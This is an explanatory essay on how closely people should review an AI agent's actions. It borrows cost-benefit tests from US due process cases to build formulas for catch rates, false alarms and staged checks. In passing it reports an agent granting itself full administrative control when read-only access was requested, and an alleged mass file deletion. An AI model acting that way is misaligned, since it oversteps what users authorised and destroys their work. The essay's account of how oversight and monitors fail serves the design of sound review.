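# How much human review an AI agent's action deserves: weighing the cost of error against the cost of review

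## AI agents, their actions and the ways people review them

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, pursues a goal by taking steps on a computer. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering, an agent can open files, run programs, fill in forms and write to people, choosing each step based on the result of the previous one. Companies use agents to process documents, answer customers and write software, often without anyone watching every step. This saves a lot of labour, but a mistake can reach a bank account or a customer's inbox before anyone has looked at it, so someone has to decide how much to check each step.

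No definition of an agent commands general agreement. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the company that makes the Claude models, any AI system with tools that let it act was an agent, whether it ran code or sent messages to other agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, require a loop as well: the system plans, acts, observes the outcome and repeats. The loop matters for review, because an error at one step becomes the starting point of the next. (Words like "plan" describe a pattern in the output, as Reid and colleagues caution, and imply nothing about human-like thought.)

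Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists four parts of an agent: the model, the tools it can use, the environment it runs in, and a harness, meaning the instructions and guardrails around the model. A harness for expense claims might include instructions to flag anything over a hundred dollars, or to submit nothing until the user confirms. For Reid and colleagues, the harness is also the software that turns the model's output into actions, and it can include approval checkpoints. A checkpoint in that software can stop an action even when the model's output gives no sign of doubt.

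### A short task, step by step

An agent action is a step by which an AI agent changes something outside its own reasoning. Suppose the manager of a small wholesaler asks an agent to correct the delivery charge in a price list, rebuild the catalogue from it and send the result to a customer. The agent reads the price list, edits it, runs a command to rebuild the catalogue and emails the catalogue to the customer. Every step except reading the price list is an action.

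When an agent reads a price list, it changes nothing, but reading can make its later actions more likely to go wrong. A file or web page may contain a prompt injection, which is an instruction that an attacker has hidden there for the agent to follow.

Editing a file is a mild action for an AI agent when the user can undo it. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, saves the state of the files before each request from the user, who can rewind to any saved point. Anthropic's documentation warns that rewinding does not cover files changed by shell commands. If a shell command overwrites last month's catalogue, the old version is gone unless the user has another copy. The same change to a file can thus be reversible through one tool and permanent through another, and a reviewer who looks only at what changed will miss the difference.

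Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in a sample of nearly a million appeared to be irreversible. Its example was an email to a customer, which the sender can apologise for but can't take back. Claude classified the actions one at a time, without seeing the whole task. If the estimate is about right, few actions are irreversible, but jobs that include one are much less rare, because a job of 125 steps would contain one on average.

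### Forms of review, from lightest to heaviest

Review intensity is how much checking an action gets. Logging is at the light end. Software records each action as it happens so that someone can read the record later if needed. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes a control layer that records the type of action, the agents involved, the details of the request and the decision to permit or refuse it. A log takes up storage but takes almost none of anyone's time. A log can't stop an action, but it is useful because it helps people find an error while they can still undo it.

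With sampling, a person reviews a fraction of the agent's actions, say one in twenty, after they happen. The agent never waits, and the reviewer spends time only on the sampled actions. The reviewer can reverse some errors and learn which kinds of action tend to go wrong, but can't recall an email that has already been sent. A programmer who lets an agent edit freely and then reads through all the changes is also reviewing after the fact, but checks every edit instead of a sample. Anthropic offers a Claude Code setting for people who work that way.

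An automated check happens before the action and needs no person. A classifier (a model that sorts things into kinds) or a second language model examines the proposed action, then allows it, blocks it or escalates it to a human. Luo and Leon-Garcia add the option to sanitise, where software alters the action, for instance by removing private data, and then lets it proceed. In Claude Code's version, called auto mode, the user's own rules apply first. Most reading, and most edits inside the working folder, then pass without a check, and nearly everything else goes to the classifier. By Anthropic's account, each check sends part of the session's transcript along with the pending action, which uses some computing and adds a short delay. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in total, an interactive session goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several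 of the company's plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so for many programmers another model is now the first reviewer of an agent's action.

An approval prompt pauses the agent until a person allows or refuses the action. The prompt takes time to read and interrupts that person's train of thought, and the agent can sit idle for hours if they are away. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes agents that notify someone by email or chat and resume when the answer comes. Sometimes no answer comes, so the approval workflow in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) has three outcomes: approved, rejected and timed out. The organisation has to decide in advance whether a timeout cancels the action or keeps it on hold.

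When a person approves a whole plan, they review many actions at once, before any of them runs. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent investigates, writes out what it intends to do and normally cannot edit files until the user agrees. The user spends more time on this one review but less on the job as a whole. However, the user is approving an intention, and the command that eventually runs may differ from what the plan led them to expect. When approving the plan, the user also chooses whether the edits then go ahead under lighter checks or come up for review one by one.

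Two-person approval, as when a bank requires two signatures on a large payment, also comes before the action. It takes two people's time, plus the wait for the slower of them. The second approval adds protection only if the second person checks the action instead of trusting the first. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* recommends human approval for actions that include permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process. These would also be natural candidates for a second reviewer.

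Prohibition is the strictest form of review. Someone decides before the agent starts that it may never take a certain kind of action, so no reviewer spends time on individual cases. Deny rules in Anthropic's Claude Code apply in every mode, including the one that turns off the other checks. A ban also blocks all the sound work that falls under it. If the wholesaler had forbidden its agent to send email, the agent could not send customers wrong messages, but the manager would have to send all the correct ones by hand.

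Most real systems combine these forms of review. Anthropic notes that a user can let Claude read a calendar freely but still require approval before it sends an invitation.

### Two kinds of mistake

An action is wrong if it is harmful or if it goes beyond what the user authorised, even when it does no damage. Anthropic describes an internal incident in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. That role might never have hurt anyone, but choosing it was wrong because nobody had authorised that much control.

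A review policy can let a wrong action through or stop a sound one. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the Anthropic post that introduced the automated check, warned users that the classifier might allow a risky action when the user's intent was ambiguous or when it lacked context about the user's systems, and that it might occasionally block a harmless one. A review's catch rate, d, is the share of wrong actions it stops, and its false alarm rate, f, is the share of sound actions it blocks. Each false alarm has a cost, w, which may be a few seconds of the user's time to overrule it or the value of work that never gets done.

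Stricter settings usually catch more wrong actions but also block more sound ones. For example, some commands in Git, a program that keeps past versions of files, can discard changes the user has not yet saved to the history. Auto mode blocks these commands by default, on the assumption that they will discard such changes. This protects users who would have lost work, but it also delays those who meant to discard the changes.

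A wrongly blocked action annoys someone at once, but a wrong action that is allowed through may go unnoticed for months. An organisation that adjusts its review policy in response to complaints will therefore probably loosen it, regardless of which mistake does more harm.

### Why not review everything, or nothing

When an agent asks a person to approve every action, the person may end up reviewing very little, even though the records show a human approval for each one. Claude Code once came close to asking about everything by default, with a prompt for every file edit and every command, and Anthropic conceded that nobody could start a large task and walk away. Developers faced dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Reading two hundred prompts at fifteen seconds each would take fifty minutes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting approval fatigue,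 in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of prompts, and some switch the prompts off.

In Anthropic's data, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in the most complex. Anthropic thinks one likely reason is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

Reviewing none of an agent's actions fails more suddenly. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an alleged case in which Claude Code wiped out a developer's work at more than 450 files a second. If the account is right, the deletion was too fast for anyone reading a log to stop it. Going without review is more defensible inside a sandbox, an isolated area where the agent can reach little of value. The isolation limits the harm an action can do, but it also limits useful work. An agent without network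 access cannot email the catalogue, and according to Anthropic, each new capability that users want inside the sandbox needs configuring.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a small model to show when it would be best to review every action or none. If every unreviewed action carries the same expected harm and every review costs the same, the policy with the lowest total cost is to review everything when the harm exceeds the cost of review, and nothing when it does not. Reviewing only some actions can become the best policy once errors spread, so that an unreviewed mistake makes later unreviewed actions more harmful. In the model's example, where harm is a third of review cost, the best policy reviews about a fifth of actions. That fraction depends heavily on the assumed rate at which errors spread.

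The assumption that all errors do equal harm is the weaker part. It fails for the wholesaler's task, where a wrong edit takes a moment to rewind but a wrong email may lose a customer. When actions differ this much, a mixture makes sense even if no error spreads. The model also assumes that reviewers catch every error, since it counts no harm from reviewed actions.

### What a review is worth

Four quantities decide whether a particular review is worth having. For the email to the customer, the error probability, p, is the chance that the email is wrong, for example because it has the old price list attached or is going to the wrong firm. The harm, H, is the loss if a wrong email goes out, minus whatever the manager can put right afterwards. The catch rate, d, is the share of wrong emails that this manager, reading at this speed, would stop. The review cost, c, is the minute of reading and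 the delay. A review is worth having when the harm it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost, with an allowance for the sound emails it would hold up. Someone has to estimate these quantities, because they can't be read off the action itself.

Agent designers already use cut-offs that depend on such estimates. The escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* sends a decision to a person when the agent's chance of success falls below a threshold, when the action is irreversible, or when its cost exceeds a spending limit. The rule doesn't specify the threshold or the limit. Can we calculate them from p, H, d and c, and so determine how closely people review each action? And could we trust the results?

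Procedural law, the rules on how courts and officials must reach their decisions, is a natural place to look for guidance on how much review an AI agent's action deserves. An official who withdraws a trading licence may have the facts wrong. A hearing beforehand would catch some of those errors, but it would also take up staff time and leave some dishonest traders in business for longer. No government can hold a full trial before every decision, but few people would accept one that never held a hearing. American judges have weighed such considerations since 1976 under the Mathews test, the Supreme Court's three-factor test for how much procedure the government owes before it takes something from a person. Economists who study law compare error cost, the probability of an error multiplied by the harm if it occurs, with direct cost, what a procedure costs to run whether or not it prevents an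 error. Legal scholars have criticized this kind of balancing for half a century, and their objections may be as useful to someone supervising an AI agent as the method itself.

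## How courts weigh the cost of error against the cost of procedure

In *An Economic Approach to Legal Procedure and Judicial Administration*, Posner (1973) argued that procedure should minimize the sum of direct costs and error costs. Direct costs include the time of judges, lawyers, jurors and witnesses, as well as paper and ink. Error costs come from wrong decisions. For example, a company that escapes liability for accidents it caused has less reason to buy safety equipment, so more people get hurt. Minimizing that sum means not spending another dollar on hearings to prevent less than a dollar's worth of error.

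Posner applied this reasoning to whether someone facing deportation or the loss of a licence should get a hearing like a trial. He would estimate how much error costs would rise without the hearing, then compare that increase with the cost of holding it. Lawyers tended to rely instead on a gut sense of fairness, or on whether the law classed the sanction as a penalty. Suppose a licence is worth $20,000 to its holder, and officials wrongly revoke 10% of licences when they decide on paper but 4% when they hold a hearing. A hearing cuts the expected error cost from $2,000 to $800 a case, so it is worth holding if it costs less than $1,200. A fuller calculation would also count the dishonest traders who keep their licences by persuading officials at a hearing.

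The method works only if it is possible, at least in principle, to put a price on the consequences of a wrong decision, so that error costs and direct costs are on the same scale. Posner thought it could then work even for laws whose purpose is not economic, though it would rarely give more than crude approximations. Critics who value a hearing because it respects a person's dignity doubt that such consequences can be priced. Courts also sometimes accept less accuracy on purpose, as when American judges exclude evidence that the police found through an illegal search, though Posner treated that rule as an exception.

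Posner thought that large cases as a class could have lower total error costs than small ones. When more money is at stake, both sides usually spend more on lawyers and evidence, which makes a wrong result less likely. This only applies if the parties have a proceeding to spend the money on, and someone whom the government denies a hearing does not. It would be unwise to assume that an AI agent's errors also become less likely as the potential harm rises. An agent may check a $50,000 payment no more thoroughly than a $50 one unless its designers have made it do so.

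### A hearing before the loss or after it

In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments without letting them speak to the official who made the final decision. A caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility first discussed it with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that payments should stop, the city sent the recipient a letter explaining why. The recipient then had seven days to request a review by a more senior official. They could submit a written statement but could not appear in person or question witnesses. If the senior official upheld the decision, payments stopped immediately. The recipient could have a full hearing later and, if they won, would receive all the money withheld.

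In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had to give welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. The US Constitution forbids the government to take a person's property without "due process of law", and New York's officials did not dispute that this protection covered welfare. The main issue was the wait for a hearing, because someone who depends on welfare may have nothing else to live on, and a person searching for food and rent is in a poor position to fight a bureaucracy. State rules required a hearing within ten working days after payments stopped and a decision within twelve more, but officials did not keep to those limits.

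The city objected to the cost of extra hearings. It would also have to keep paying people while they waited for a hearing, and those found ineligible would probably never pay the money back. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that these costs were real, but thought that prompt hearings and better use of staff could reduce them and that the recipient's need outweighed the costs that remained.

Even so, the justices did not require a full trial. The state had to give the recipient its reasons in advance and a chance to speak to an impartial decision-maker and question hostile witnesses. The recipient could bring a lawyer, but the state did not have to provide one. Officials also did not have to compile a complete record or write a full opinion, because those mainly help a later court, and this first hearing was only meant to prevent a wrongful cut-off. Justice Hugo Black dissented, partly because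 the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe, and he complained that the decision did not indicate "what tomorrow's balance will be".

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court reached the opposite result. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972, a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him it believed his disability had ended. He replied in writing that he had arthritis of the spine and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability, but the agency stopped his benefits. He could have asked it to reconsider and then had a hearing. Instead he sued, arguing that the hearing should have come before the benefits stopped, and two lower courts agreed.

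The Supreme Court disagreed and set out the three factors of the Mathews test. The second factor has two parts, so the table gives it two rows. The last column shows the closest quantity for an agent action.

| What the Court weighed | In Eldridge's case | For an agent action |
|---|---|---|
| The private interest at stake | Income during a wait of more than a year, with full back payment if he won | Harm, H |
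| The risk of error under the existing procedure | Lower than for welfare, because most cases turned on medical reports | Error probability, p |
| The probable value of the added safeguard | Small, because doctors communicate well in writing | Catch rate, d |
| The government's interest, including cost | More hearings, and benefits for ineligible people in the meantime | Review cost, c |

A high error rate does not by itself justify more procedure, because the second factor also depends on whether the added procedure would catch the errors. Suppose officials wrongly cut off 20 people in every 100. A hearing that would correct 15 of those errors is valuable. But if all 20 come from a faulty laboratory test that nobody at the hearing would notice, the hearing corrects none of them. Similarly, a manager who approves an agent's shell commands without being able to read them will stop almost none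 of its mistakes, even if it makes many.

Much of the argument in Mathews was about this second part. Welfare decisions often depended on whether a witness was telling the truth, which is hard to judge on paper. Disability decisions usually depended on X-rays, test results and doctors' reports, and a hearing would add little to these. Eldridge's representative could also read the whole file, and the agency had explained its tentative view and invited a reply before it decided. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that a witness's honesty would matter in some disability cases, but said the rules should fit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

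In Mathews, the Court weighed the cost of error against the cost of procedure without calculating either. The two sides disputed what the reversal rate on appeal implied about the error rate, and the Court did not treat those figures as decisive. It did not estimate the cost of extra hearings, saying only that it "would not be insubstantial" and that the money might come out of other claimants' benefits. It also gave substantial weight to the good-faith judgment of the officials who designed the procedure. The Mathews test identifies what to compare, but two careful judges could apply it and disagree.

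### What a later correction is worth

Eldridge could have had a full hearing after the cut-off, with back payment for every month he had missed. If the cut-off was an error, he would lose only the use of the money while he waited. This smaller harm weakened the case for a hearing before the cut-off. The U.S. Supreme Court also relied on his right to the later hearing, and then to review by a court, before the decision became final.

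New York's welfare recipients could get back payment too. The two cases came out differently because the Court thought disabled workers could better survive the wait. Welfare went only to people in need, whereas a disabled worker might have savings, a working spouse or a private pension, and could apply for other public help. The justices conceded that the wait exceeded a year and that the hardship "may be significant", but thought it would usually be less than the hardship of losing welfare.

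Justice William Brennan, who had written the Goldberg opinion, called this speculative in his dissent. He pointed to evidence that after the benefits stopped, the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and creditors took their furniture, leaving the parents and children to sleep in one bed. Back payment of the benefits would not have recovered the house.

Brennan's point is strong, and it applies to any estimate of harm that subtracts the damage someone can repair later. If an agent deletes a shop's order database, a technician can restore the data from a backup the next day, but the shop still loses the customers who tried to order in the meantime.

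### Putting numbers on a parking ticket

Posner later weighed these costs as chief judge of the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, when he wrote the opinion in *Ada Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997). The case concerned Chicago's new system for parking tickets. The city had stopped treating parking violations as crimes, and drivers could contest a ticket by mail or in person before a private lawyer whom the city hired part-time as a hearing officer. The police officer who wrote the ticket normally did not attend, and the ticket served as the evidence. A group of drivers argued that due process required the police officer to attend so that they could cross-examine him.

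The court estimated how much attendance would cost the city and how much it would save drivers, using some figures from the case and others it assumed for the sake of argument.

| Quantity | Figure | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Tickets a year | 4 million | Reported at oral argument, undisputed |
| Tickets that drivers contest | 5%, or 200,000 | Reported at oral argument, undisputed |
| Hearings in person | A third of those, or about 67,000 | Reported at oral argument, undisputed |
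| Hearings if police had to attend | 134,000 | Supposed: the number would double |
| Hearings that police would actually attend | 67,000 | Supposed: they would miss half |
| Police time for each hearing attended | 2 hours | Supposed |
| Total police time | 134,000 hours, or 67 full-time officers | Calculated, at 2,000 hours per officer a year |
| Average fine | $55 | Midpoint of the reported range, $10 to $100 |
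| Chance of a wrong finding against the driver | 5%, falling to 2.5% if police attend | Supposed |
| Average saving for a driver | $1.38 | Calculated: $55 × 0.025 |

The court assumed the doubling because it expected more drivers to ask for a hearing if they thought the police officer might not turn up, as often happened with moving violations. A safeguard can thus increase the number of cases as well as the cost of each one. The $55 average is also uncertain, since it would be accurate only if expensive tickets were about as common as cheap ones, and the court did not say whether they were.

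The Seventh Circuit called the $1.38 "trivial" and ruled for the city. It did not estimate the cost of police time, but spending two hours of it to save $1.38 would be worthwhile only if it cost less than 69 cents an hour. The city paid its hearing officers $35 an hour. At that rate, a police officer's attendance would cost $70, which is more than the average fine, so it would lose money even if every driver were innocent and the officer's presence saved them all from being fined.

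This makes the conclusion much more secure than the estimates behind it. The 5% error rate was a guess, and a later audit of Chicago tickets gives some reason to revisit it, but no error rate could reverse the conclusion at these prices. The estimate of harm is more open to challenge because the court counted only the fine, leaving out the driver's wasted afternoon and anger at an unjust penalty. If the guessed error rates were right and police time cost $35 an hour, each wrong finding would have to do $2,800 of harm to justify the cost of police attendance. That much harm seems very unlikely from a parking ticket but quite possible from an agent's mistaken payment.

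The tally of costs was incomplete too. Hearings with two witnesses would take longer, so the city would need more hearing officers. Drivers who had parked illegally would go unpunished whenever the police officer failed to appear, which would cost the city revenue and weaken the parking laws.

Chicago's hearing officers could still summon the police officer who wrote a ticket when a case needed more evidence, and the court called this an adequate "safety valve". The city could thus avoid paying for police to attend every hearing and still have them attend in unusual cases.

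The court called the driver's right to appeal illusory and gave it no weight. Filing an appeal cost $200, while the largest possible fine was $100, so a driver who appealed and won would still be worse off than one who paid the fine. In Mathews, a later correction reduced the harm of an error because it was worth pursuing, even though it was slow. An undo function for an AI agent should be judged the same way. If a programmer needs a day to recover a file that took an hour to write, nobody will recover it, and the loss is permanent in practice.

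### How sure a decision-maker must be

A hearing can reduce doubt, but someone usually has to decide while some remains. American courts use three main standards of proof. In most civil disputes, the side making the claim wins if its account is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. Criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. An intermediate standard, "clear and convincing" evidence, applies in deportation cases and some fraud cases, among others.

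In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explained standards of proof as ways to divide the risk of error between the two sides. Frank Addington's mother had asked Texas to commit him to a mental hospital indefinitely. The trial judge told the jury to look for clear and convincing evidence, and the jury found against him, but the Texas Supreme Court held that a preponderance of the evidence would have been enough. In a dispute over money, that lower standard divides the risk about equally. The U.S. Supreme Court found an equal division unfair to Addington because a wrongful commitment could injure him far more than a wrongful release could harm the state. It required at least clear and convincing evidence.

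Addington wanted the state to have to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, as in a criminal trial, but the justices refused. They reasoned that doctors, family and friends would keep watching a patient and could get a mistaken commitment corrected. A mistaken release could also hurt the patient, who might go without treatment. And psychiatric diagnosis was so uncertain that the state might never be able to meet the criminal standard, even for people who badly needed care.

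In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court reviewed a case in which New York had ended a couple's rights to three of their children after a judge found neglect on a preponderance of the evidence. Wrongly refusing to end the parents' rights would leave the children in an uneasy temporary arrangement, but wrongly ending those rights would permanently destroy a family. The Court held, five to four, that a standard treating these errors as nearly equal violated due process, and it again required at least clear and convincing evidence.

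The dissenters wanted to judge New York's procedure as a whole, since parents already had lawyers and several hearings. The majority replied that lawyers and hearings give a judge information, but only the standard of proof sets how sure the judge must be. It also did not think an appeal could make up for a standard that was too low. The distinction is useful for reviewing agents' actions, because a reviewer with excellent logs may still approve too many of them if nobody has said how much doubt is acceptable.

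A short calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose a judge puts the chance that a defendant is guilty at q, and a wrongful conviction is s times as bad as a wrongful acquittal. If we count the harm of a wrongful acquittal as 1, convicting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × s, and acquitting has an expected cost of q. Convicting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − q) × s < q, or equivalently q > s / (s + 1).

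If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which is the preponderance standard. If a wrongful conviction is three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the judge should be more than 75% sure before convicting. Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, derives this threshold and gives the example of a murder case where a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad, which makes the threshold 10/11, or about 91%.

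The formula assumes that correct verdicts do no harm and are equally good. Günther defends this by arguing that either correct verdict gives defendants what they deserve. Critics of an earlier version objected that a correct conviction and a correct acquittal may differ in value. For instance, if convicting a guilty person also deters other criminals, acquitting that person does more harm and the threshold should be lower. Günther deliberately leaves out deterrence, but Posner included it and concluded that the data needed to find the best threshold might be impossible to obtain.

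Applied to an AI agent, the formula gives how sure a reviewer should be before allowing an action. If a wrong email would cost a firm $990 and blocking a sound one would cost $10, the firm should let the email go only if it is more than 99% likely to be sound. Doubt counts against the agent here because wrongly allowing the action is the more dangerous mistake, whereas in a criminal trial doubt protects the defendant.

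Raising the standard of proof reduces wrongful convictions but increases wrongful acquittals, just as making an automated check stricter trades one kind of error for the other. A court could avoid every wrongful conviction by convicting nobody, but it would then acquit every guilty defendant. Posner compared this to a statistical test, where a researcher can reduce both kinds of error at once only by collecting a larger sample. The equivalent for a court is spending more on evidence.

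Better evidence is sometimes easy to get. Posner considered a pedestrian who is hit by a bus and can show only that the defendant runs 80% of the buses on that route. That evidence meets the more-likely-than-not standard, but a court would probably reject the claim. Posner reasoned that a 20% chance of error is high, and that the pedestrian should have to produce more evidence if doing so is cheaper for the pedestrian than for the bus company. Likewise, a reviewer who is 80% sure of an email address should look it up before deciding whether 80% is sure enough.

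Written thresholds may also have less effect than their writers expect. In Addington, the U.S. Supreme Court admitted that no studies directly showed how jurors understood the three standards of proof, and that the standards' effect on decisions might be unknowable. It valued a higher standard partly because it might impress on jurors how serious the decision was.

Whoever sets the threshold must also count harm to other people. Posner warned that a government agency that both prosecutes and judges may give too much weight to successful prosecutions, because it gains from them and does not bear the harm to the innocent people it punishes. That was a strong argument for letting courts review the agency's findings. A company has a similar incentive when a fast agent saves it money and its customers bear most of the losses. It could calculate its own savings and losses correctly and still choose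 too little review.

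## A rule for reviewing a single agent action

A judge applying the Mathews test weighs its factors without assigning them numbers. For an agent action, someone can estimate each factor as a number and combine the estimates in a short formula.

The private interest becomes harm, H, which includes the cost of repairing whatever can be put right.

The risk of error becomes the error probability, p. The U.S. Supreme Court asked about the risk "through the procedures used", so p is the chance of an error that existing checks have missed. If a classifier already screens an agent's commands, p is the error rate among the commands it lets through. The "probable value, if any" of a further safeguard becomes the catch rate, d, which is the share of the remaining errors that the new review would stop.

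The administrative burden becomes the review cost, c, which can be much more than the reviewer's time. Posner (1982), in *Sutton v. City of Milwaukee*, considered whether the police had to offer a hearing before towing an illegally parked car. By the time the city had notified the owner, the car would be gone, so requiring a hearing would have meant giving up towing. Similarly, if an agent must lock a hacked account within a minute, an approval an hour later is useless.

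The Mathews test has no separate factor for false alarms. The Court counted payments to ineligible people as part of the government's interest. *Parameterizing Mathews versus Eldridge* (Chandler, 2011) presents an interactive model that assigns a separate cost to each of the two kinds of error. In one of its examples, the slightly less accurate procedure has the lower total cost. The rule for agents also accounts for false alarms separately, using the false alarm rate, f, and the cost of each false alarm, w.

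With no review, the expected loss from an action is p × H. With review, there are three costs: the review itself, the errors that the reviewer misses, and the sound actions that the reviewer blocks. Review is worth having when they add up to less than p × H:

c + p × (1 − d) × H + (1 − p) × f × w < p × H

Subtracting the missed errors from both sides leaves

p × d × H > c + (1 − p) × f × w.

The left side is the harm that the review prevents on average. The right side is its cost, including false alarms.

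### Deleting data and editing a file

Suppose an agent proposes to delete a table of old orders from a company's live database. The deletion has a 1% chance of being wrong, perhaps because another program still uses the table, and a wrong deletion would cost $20,000. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each request, at $60 an hour, would catch half of the wrong deletions but also block 3% of the correct ones. Each correct deletion blocked would cost $50, because an engineer would have to explain it and run it later.

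- Benefit: 0.01 × 0.5 × $20,000 = $100
- Cost: $5 + 0.99 × 0.03 × $50 = $6.49

Review saves about $93.50 per deletion on average. It will still look like a waste of time to the reviewer, because only one review in 200 catches a wrong deletion.

Suppose the agent instead proposes an edit that the user can undo. The edit is five times as likely to be wrong, at 5%, but a wrong edit costs only $4 of someone's time. The same reviewer would prevent 10 cents of harm on average (0.05 × 0.5 × $4), which covers the cost of six seconds of reading.

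### The shortcut that assumes perfect review

A common shortcut is to review an action whenever p × H exceeds c, which assumes that reviewers catch every error and never block a sound action. American negligence law has a rule of the same form, the Learned Hand formula, under which someone is negligent for skipping a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the loss.

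For the deletion, the shortcut doubles the benefit to $200 but still leads to the right decision. It fails when the stakes are moderate. Suppose 2% of an agent's emails to customers are wrong and each wrong email costs $400. The expected harm is $8 per email and a review costs $5, so the shortcut favors review. But a reviewer who catches half of the errors prevents only $4 of expected harm, and false alarms raise the cost of a review to $6.47, so the firm would lose an average of $2.47 on each email reviewed.

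Posner stated the shortcut in Sutton, where he defined the benefit of a hearing as the value of the property multiplied by the probability of error without the hearing. But when he applied this definition, he counted only the errors that a hearing would prevent. One man had lost his car for two months because the authorities mislaid it after towing it. The harm was serious, but nobody suggested that he had parked legally, so a hearing before the tow would not have helped him. Posner (1997) did the same in *Van Harken v. City of Chicago*, counting only the errors that police attendance would prevent. The shortcut would have doubled the benefit, from $1.38 to $2.75 per driver.

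Leaving out the catch rate also makes it harder to explain why a review is useless. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin applies the Hand formula to a hospital whose AI tool finds tumours from patterns in a scan that no doctor can see, and concludes that the burden of checking the tool approaches infinity. It seems clearer to say that the doctor can easily look at the scan but has a catch rate near zero. A hospital that thinks the problem is the burden of checking might give the doctor more time, which would not help.

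### Break-even values

All the figures for the deletion are guesses, and the catch rate may be the hardest to guess. Instead of estimating it, the company can calculate the rate below which review costs more than it saves. Review costs $6.49 and the expected harm without it is $200, so the break-even catch rate is 6.49 / 200, or about 3.2%. The company can find break-even values for the other quantities in the same way, changing one at a time.

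| Quantity | Guess | Review of the deletion pays if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, d | 50% | above 3.2% |
| Harm, H | $20,000 | above about $1,300 |
| Error probability, p | 1% | above 0.065%, or about 1 in 1,500 |
| Review cost, c | $5 | below about $98.50 |
| Cost of a false alarm, w | $50 | below about $3,200 |

Checking whether a reviewer catches more than 3.2% of errors is much easier than measuring the catch rate exactly. Reid and colleagues recommend planting known errors among the requests sent to people for approval. If a reviewer stopped five out of twenty planted errors, the reviewer's true catch rate for errors of that kind would almost certainly be above 3.2%.

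Break-even values can be falsely reassuring, however, because several guesses may be wrong at once. Any one of the catch rate, the harm or the error probability could alone be 15 times too high without changing the decision. But if all three were 2.5 times too high, the benefit would fall to $6.40 and review would no longer pay. This could easily happen if the person making the estimates wanted to justify an existing review process.

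### How much review to buy

Posner's rule for spending on hearings also applies to the time a reviewer spends on an agent's action. The reviewer should stop when another minute of review would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

Suppose that every five minutes of reading catches half of the errors still left in the deletion request. The first five minutes prevent $100 of expected harm, the next five prevent $50, and the next three blocks prevent $25, $12.50 and $6.25. A sixth block would prevent $3.13 and cost $5, so the reviewer should stop after 25 minutes. This calculation leaves out false alarms. The totals don't show this stopping point, because thirty minutes of review would cost $30 and prevent $197 of harm even though the last five minutes cost more than they save.

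Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, derive a general version. If each minute of review removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk, at rate κ, and a minute costs θ, the best length of review is

(1/κ) × log(κ × p × H / θ),

or zero if this is negative. Because of the logarithm, doubling either the chance of an error or the harm adds a fixed amount of time, which is five minutes in the deletion example. A tenfold increase in harm therefore justifies only about 17 more minutes. No review is worthwhile when p is below θ / (κ × H). For the $4 edit this threshold is above 100%, so even an edit that was certainly wrong would not justify a minute of reading at this reviewer's catch rate.

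Bartolucci and Vivo also allow for errors that no amount of reading would reveal. If a quarter of wrong deletions were like this, the reviewer should stop after 20 minutes instead of 25, although more harm would remain. In their model, θ also rises when other work is waiting for the same reviewer.

Reviewers may not adjust their effort this smoothly. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reports 540 sessions in which a Claude model checked drafts written by another AI. The instructions set the time for a full check at 27 minutes and the time lost to a missed error at ten hours, so checking everything saved time on average if more than 4.5% of drafts contained an error. If checks caught only half of the errors, that threshold would be 9%. The average amount checked rose with the logarithm of the error rate, but almost every review covered either the whole draft or none of it. At a 5% error rate,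 where the expected time for the two choices was nearly the same, 54% of reviews covered every line.

### One reviewer, two reviewers or a staged check

A company can also add a second reviewer or use a staged check, in which an automated check screens every action and sends suspicious ones to a person. The table gives the total expected cost of each arrangement, including the cost of errors that get through. The single reviewer has the same catch rate, false alarm rate and costs as before. The two reviewers work independently, and either can block an action. The automated check costs 2 cents and flags 80% of wrong actions and 10% of sound ones.

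| Arrangement | Share of errors caught | Deletion | Email | Edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0% | $200.00 | $8.00 | $0.20 |
| One reviewer | 50% | $106.49 | $10.47 | $6.53 |
| Two reviewers | 75% | $62.93 | $14.90 | $12.86 |
| Staged check | 40% | $120.70 | $5.54 | $0.96 |

The cheapest arrangement is two reviewers for the deletion, a staged check for the email and no review for the edit. The staged check works for emails because 14% of the emails it forwards to a reviewer are wrong, compared with 2% of all emails, so the reviewer catches many more errors in the same time. It is a poor choice for deletions because one in five wrong deletions never reaches a person.

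The second reviewer of the deletion adds $50 of benefit for $6.44, but only if the two reviewers make independent mistakes. If both rely on the same misleading summary from the agent, the second will miss most of the errors the first missed. The second review is still worth its cost if it catches more than about 6.4% of them.

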